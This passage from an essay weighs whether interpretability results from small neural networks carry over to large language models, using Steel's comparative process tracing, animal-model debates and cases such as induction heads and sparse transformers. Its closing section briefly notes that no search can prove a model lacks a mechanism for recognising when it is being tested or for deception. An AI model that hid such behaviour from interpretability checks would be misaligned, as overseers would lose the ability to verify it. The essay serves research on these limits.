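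2. A result in the model supports a conclusion about the target only if the two are alike in the respects that produce the result.
3. To establish that they are alike in those respects, researchers would have to know how the target produces the result.
4. Researchers who knew that would not need the model.

If all four premises are true, extrapolation is either unjustified or unnecessary. One response is to treat a result in the model as a hypothesis and test it in the target. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that this is often impossible, since researchers usually chose the model because they could not experiment on the target.

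Critics of animal research had made a similar argument. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, hold that an animal can reveal the causes of a human disease only if it does not differ from humans in any causally relevant way. Researchers can be confident of that only after tests on humans, which the animal tests were supposed to replace.

LaFollette and Shanks also reject inferring a shared mechanism from a shared function or from close kinship. Pigs, rats and humans all break down phenol, but humans process about 80% of it by a reaction that pigs largely lack. Rats and mice are close relatives, yet tests for cancer-causing chemicals gave the same result in both species for only about 70% of the substances tested. The Clock and Pizza networks show that the inference from function fails for neural networks too, since both add perfectly but use different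 methods.

In their view, animals can still be a good source of hypotheses even when they are a poor way to test them. A scientist who knew that pigs process 95% of phenol by one reaction might have guessed that humans do the same, but the human figure is 12%. Data from rats would have suggested a better guess. Both guesses were reasonable, and only human data could decide between them. The small addition networks were a source of hypotheses about GPT-J in the same way.

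The first premise is much weaker for neural networks than for people, because researchers can experiment directly on openly available language models. They use small networks mainly because they don't know what to look for in a large one. The circle is hardest to escape for private models and models that don't exist yet, so it affects most questions about future frontier models.

### Comparing only the stages that may differ

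Steel rejects the third premise. He argues that researchers need not understand the whole target if they can compare it with the model at a few well-chosen points. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the model's mechanism stage by stage. They then examine the target only at the stages where it is likely to differ from the model in ways that would change the result. *Models and mechanisms*, which also proposes this method, says that any account of extrapolation has to cope with both relevant differences between model and target and limited information about the target.

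One late stage can sometimes settle several earlier ones. Suppose a cause C affects an outcome Y through a chain of stages:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose also that every influence of C on Y has to pass through E, which Steel calls a bottleneck. As Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, if changing C also changes E in the target, any differences at X, A, Z or B have not blocked the effect, so researchers don't need to examine those stages.

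Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould on food. It had caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so scientists wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Giving people aflatoxin to find out would have been unethical.

Scientists compared the stages instead. Mice, rats and humans all convert aflatoxin into a reactive compound at similar rates, though mice may do so somewhat faster. Mice then neutralise this compound very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats the compound binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation, and they found the same mutation in human cells grown in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better model. Trott notes a gap in the comparison, because the human cells were in a dish and the rat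 cells were in living animals. A sceptic could ask for the same test on rat cells in a dish.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, deny that the example escapes the circle. The evidence that humans resemble rats at each stage came from studies of humans or human samples, and they argue that once such studies exist, the evidence from rats is redundant. They likewise argue that anyone who knows where the bottlenecks are in the target no longer needs to know what happens upstream of them in the model.

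This objection overestimates the human evidence. Experiments on cells in a dish can show that aflatoxin causes mutations, but not that the mutations lead to tumours in a living body. Surveys of exposed people could show more tumours but had trouble separating the effects of aflatoxin from those of hepatitis B. The rat experiments supplied the link between these two kinds of evidence. According to Khosrowi, the information about the target should not be enough by itself to reveal the effect. The human evidence about aflatoxin arguably meets this standard, although Khosrowi mentions that another philosopher, Reiss, has questioned this.

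Howick and colleagues are more persuasive when they ask how researchers know they have found every route to the outcome. Doctors once gave certain patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, because extra heartbeats seemed to lead to sudden death. A trial assigned 1,827 heart attack patients to one of three such drugs or a placebo. Of the patients on either of two of these drugs, 4.5% died of cardiac arrest or an abnormal heart rhythm, compared with 1.2% of those on the placebo. The drugs had set off another, unsuspected mechanism. A stage is a bottleneck only if every route passes through it, and a language model has a great many possible routes from input to output.

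### When agreement among models helps

*Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis* (Wilde and Parkkinen, 2019) gives a reason to trust some extrapolations anyway. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke and coal tar, as a cause of cancer in humans, although studies of cancer in humans were not enough to establish this. The chemical causes tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks. A result that depended on something peculiar to mice would be unlikely to appear in ducks too. Scientists also found evidence that the main steps by which the chemical damages DNA occur in people, and they found the damage itself in chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers. Wilde and Parkkinen do not claim that the animal results would have been enough without this human evidence.

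The argument works only if the models differ in ways that could have changed the result. Networks with different designs, tasks and training rules therefore provide stronger evidence than networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The toy models of superposition vary in several of these ways, but all of them use features that researchers invented, so their agreement cannot rule out that the result depends on invented features.

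Wilde and Parkkinen also report Steel's point that more specific conclusions need closer similarity. It takes less evidence to show that a chemical can cause cancer in humans than to show how many cases a given dose will cause. By the same reasoning, the claim that features share dimensions in language models needs less evidence than the claim that they start sharing them at a density of 0.18.

Khosrowi identifies a limit on extrapolation that matters for models nobody has trained yet. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns something that has not happened. Suppose free mosquito nets reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do the same in another region that has never had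 any. People there might use the nets for fishing. Officials cannot settle the question from the second region's existing health records, because nobody there has received a net.

Whether GPT-J's circles help it add is an attributive question, since GPT-J already exists, but whether next year's frontier model will add in the same way is a predictive one. Khosrowi suggests that officials could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents how they would use the nets. The nearest equivalents for a future language model are probably tests on its immediate predecessor and on partly trained versions of the new model, though neither can rule out a mechanism that appears only late in training.

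### How an induction head works

The induction head provides a good test of these ideas, because researchers have followed it from very small language models to fairly large ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" appears again, the head raises the score for "Lovelace" as the next word. It does this with help from an earlier head:

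1. When the text first mentions "Ada Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer looks back one place from "Lovelace" and adds a note to the activations there that the previous word was "Ada".
2. When "Ada" appears again, the induction head, which is in a later layer, searches the preceding text for a place with that note.
3. It finds the note at "Lovelace" and directs its attention there.
4. It copies the identity of "Lovelace" into the activations at the second "Ada", which raises the score for "Lovelace" as the next word.

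Real models work with tokens, so a name may take several steps. The method doesn't depend on facts about Ada Lovelace and works equally well on random tokens, provided the sequence occurs twice. Researchers use repeated random sequences to identify these heads.

An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot carry out this procedure, because the second head needs the first head's output as input. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported induction heads in two-layer transformers that had attention heads but no neuron layers, and found none in one-layer versions. Those networks were tiny, but they were trained on ordinary text.

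### Following induction heads into larger models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The paper measures this ability as the difference between the model's average loss on the 500th token of a text and on the 50th. A model that makes good use of the extra 450 tokens should predict the later token better.

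"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 transformers. The smallest had one attention layer and no MLP layers, and the largest had about 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither change.

Two things that happen together in training may have a common cause, so the team also intervened. They changed the design of some small networks so that each position could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer networks formed induction heads and showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer networks did both earlier than usual. The team also made more than 50,000 removals of single attention heads from the smaller trained models. Removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context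 learning.

Olsson and colleagues did not remove induction heads from the largest models. Their evidence for those models was that the heads existed and that they formed as in-context learning improved. This evidence was weaker because other abilities may have developed over the same part of training. The researchers acknowledged this, describing their case as strong and causal for small models without neuron layers but correlational for large models.

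The comparison had an important gap by Steel's standard. The researchers had checked that large models contain heads that find and copy repeated tokens, but they had not checked the last stage, where those heads would produce in-context learning. Large models are most likely to differ from small ones at that stage, because they have many more heads that could produce in-context learning in another way.

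Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested that stage in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), comparing induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models of up to about seven billion weights. A function-vector head responds to the task that a set of examples illustrates. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then ends with "tall". An induction head that only copies cannot produce "short", because the word has not appeared. A function-vector head adds a signal that stands for something like "give the opposite", and researchers can insert this signal into a different prompt to make the model give opposites.

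Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind of head and measured how well the models learned tasks from a few examples. Performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. They found that many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training, and speculated that learning to copy helps a model learn the more complex method.

The earlier explanation therefore holds only in part for larger models. They do contain induction heads, but these heads are not the main reason they learn from a few examples. The function-vector heads provide a way around the supposed bottleneck, like the unsuspected effect of the heart drugs.

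The two studies also measured different outcomes. Olsson and colleagues found that their measure of in-context learning, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens, stayed roughly constant across models of very different sizes. Larger models are much better than small ones at learning tasks from examples, so this measure must leave out a good deal of what Yin and Steinhardt tested. Induction heads could still account for much of the improvement between those tokens, where repeated names and phrases are common. A researcher who extends a result to a larger model has to consider the same outcome as well as the same mechanism.

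Published failures like this one are valuable because a list of successes can mislead. LaFollette and Shanks discuss the claim that all of the roughly 30 chemicals known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats. But in one test, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that were probably harmless to people. If half of all candidate chemicals caused cancer in humans and these rates held, a positive result in rats would raise the probability that a chemical causes cancer in humans from 50% to only about 51%. Similarly, researchers would need a record of the mechanisms that appeared in small networks but were absent or unimportant in large ones to know how far to trust small networks. LaFollette and Shanks think medical journals and histories under-report failures, and interpretability may well have the same problem.

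### Building a model that is easier to compare

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the comparison easier by changing the small model. They trained transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, and a feature was less able to spread across many neurons.

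For each of several simple tasks, the team removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the quotation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

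These networks fall between a toy model and an ordinary language model. They learn from real code, and training decides which features they have, but the researchers have ruled out most of the ways an ordinary network might connect those features, so an ordinary model that closes quotations correctly may use a different circuit. Replacing a frontier model with a sparse one is also impractical. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and the team could not yet scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

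The team's preliminary answer was to build bridges between a sparse model and an existing ordinary model. A bridge is a pair of trained translators at each stage of the calculation. One converts the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's form, and the other converts them back. Training is meant to keep the combined system's predictions accurate when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other. Researchers can then change an interpretable part of the sparse model, such as the record of which quotation mark opened the text, and translate that change into the ordinary model. In early tests, the ordinary model's output changed in the expected way.

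Bridges are a direct form of comparative process tracing, since they compare the two models at every stage. But a translator can succeed even if the two models don't share a mechanism. To close quotations correctly, the ordinary model must somehow represent the type of quotation mark, so a translator may find and alter that information even if the model computes it quite differently. The test would be more convincing if the sparse circuit also predicted the ordinary model's mistakes, such as which unusual arrangements of quotation marks it would fail to close correctly. Results from small models would also not show whether bridges work at the scale of a frontier model.

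### Looking for interference in a language model

A similar comparison for superposition must show that overlapping features interfere as the toy model predicts. *Case Study*, the assessment of the superposition hypothesis, suggests using double dissociation, a test from neuroscience. Removing feature A should harm the task that needs A but spare the task that needs B, and removing B should do the reverse. *Case Study* reports that toy models pass this test, apart from small, predictable side effects, but that nobody has assembled comparable results for a real language model.

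The side effects are not always small, even in the toy model. Suppose features A and B have directions **a** and **b**, each of length 1, and their overlap is c = **a** · **b**. Removing everything along **a** changes **b** into **b** − c**a**. A network that reads B along its original direction then receives

**b** · (**b** − c**a**) = 1 − c²

of B's signal. With an overlap of 0.1, B keeps 99%. In a regular pentagon, two of the other features keep about 90% and the remaining two only about 35%. If A and B are opposites, removing A removes B completely. The assessment describes the toy model's features as nearly at right angles, which is wrong for opposites and for some features in a pentagon.

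The formula suggests a better test for a language model. Researchers could measure the overlaps between many pairs of features, remove one feature from each pair, and see whether the damage to the other follows c². The algebra holds for any two directions, so the test would show whether the model's behaviour follows it. The damage will not match c² if later layers read the remaining feature along some other direction or correct the interference. The test would still need a reliable list of features, and its result would be weak evidence if the features came from a method that tends to find directions even in untrained networks.

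*Case Study* also complains that some papers about sparse autoencoders treat superposition as established in real models. This is fair to say of those papers, because such autoencoders can return more features than neurons for reasons other than superposition. It is less fair as a criticism of research on small networks in general. Elhage and colleagues stated explicitly what they had not shown, and Liu and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, went on to examine language models directly. A paper about a toy model does not need such a check if it presents its claim about language models as a hypothesis, but later papers are wrong to cite that hypothesis as a finding.

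The assessment is part of a grading scheme that scores interpretability results on five criteria, including whether the concept is clear and whether the result extends to other networks. Its case studies are unsigned and are best treated as one proposal rather than the field's agreed standard. The scheme rightly separates how well researchers understand a network from how far the result extends, but some of its verdicts are unreliable.

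A companion assessment, also called *Case Study*, gives its top grade, "Validated (within scope)", to the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. It says that their explanation covers every weight and all of the network's computation, but they could not replace 79 of the 512 neurons with their formulas. It also says that each frequency serves its own set of questions, whereas the network adds up the scores from all its frequencies on every question. The assessment lists as unknown whether larger models such as Pythia represent numbers in a similar way for arithmetic, although Kantamneni and Tegmark reported evidence of this in a Pythia model in 2025. The top grade is reasonable for the central finding, but a reader who relied on the assessment would think the explanation more complete than it is and its wider relevance less tested.

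### What to compare for each kind of claim

How much evidence researchers need from a language model depends on what they want to claim about it. The table applies Steel's method to six kinds of claim. This application is an interpretation, since Steel did not write about neural networks.

| Claim about language models | What to compare | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model uses the mechanism | The effect of changing the mechanism inside that model | The same outputs as the small network |
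| The mechanism is the main cause of an ability | The effects of removing it and of removing its rivals, measured on that ability | The mechanism is present, or forms when the ability does |
| A number from the small network applies | The quantities that set the number, such as how often features occur together, followed by a new prediction | The effect has the same direction |
| Most language models use the mechanism | Models with different designs, training data and origins | Repeated training runs, or several copies of one original |
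| A future model will use the mechanism | The training conditions that produce it, and partly trained versions of the new model | Its presence in past models |
| A model lacks the mechanism | Every way in which the model could carry it out, and every kind of input that could trigger it | A thorough search that found nothing |

Claims lower in the table are harder to support. One successful experiment can show that a model uses circles to represent numbers, but no single experiment can show that it lacks a mechanism for, say, recognising when researchers are testing it. Claims that a mechanism is absent are also the hardest to extend from small networks to frontier models.

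A small network may be unable to contain a mechanism that a larger model uses. Someone who studied only one-layer transformers would find no induction heads, however carefully she looked, but she would be wrong to expect none in larger models, because they appear in transformers with two layers. A frontier model has many more layers than any network that researchers have traced completely, and each extra layer could make possible something that the small network cannot do.

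Removing a part may also have no visible effect because another part does the same job. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer has a score of 1. Removing either head leaves the right answer ahead by 1, so a researcher who removes one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Removing both makes the model give the wrong answer. A small network trained on one task may have little room for such backups. In a large model with 1,000 heads, there are 499,500 pairs to test and more than 166 million groups of three.

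Some mechanisms may operate only on rare inputs. If a mechanism becomes active on one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering it. A 95% chance would require about three million prompts, and researchers would still have to notice the effect. In modular addition, they can try all 12,769 questions in a few moments.

Researchers may also search for the wrong thing, as the first team to study the Othello network did when it looked for black and white pieces. It could have tested every layer on every possible game and still missed the directions in the network.

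A claim that a small network lacks some mechanism can extend to larger networks if it rests on a proof rather than a search. Elhage and colleagues' linear network gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions, and the same proof applies to any larger network that meets the same conditions. Language models do not meet them because they have nonlinear layers. Nobody has a comparable proof for a mechanism such as deception, or even a definition precise enough to begin one.
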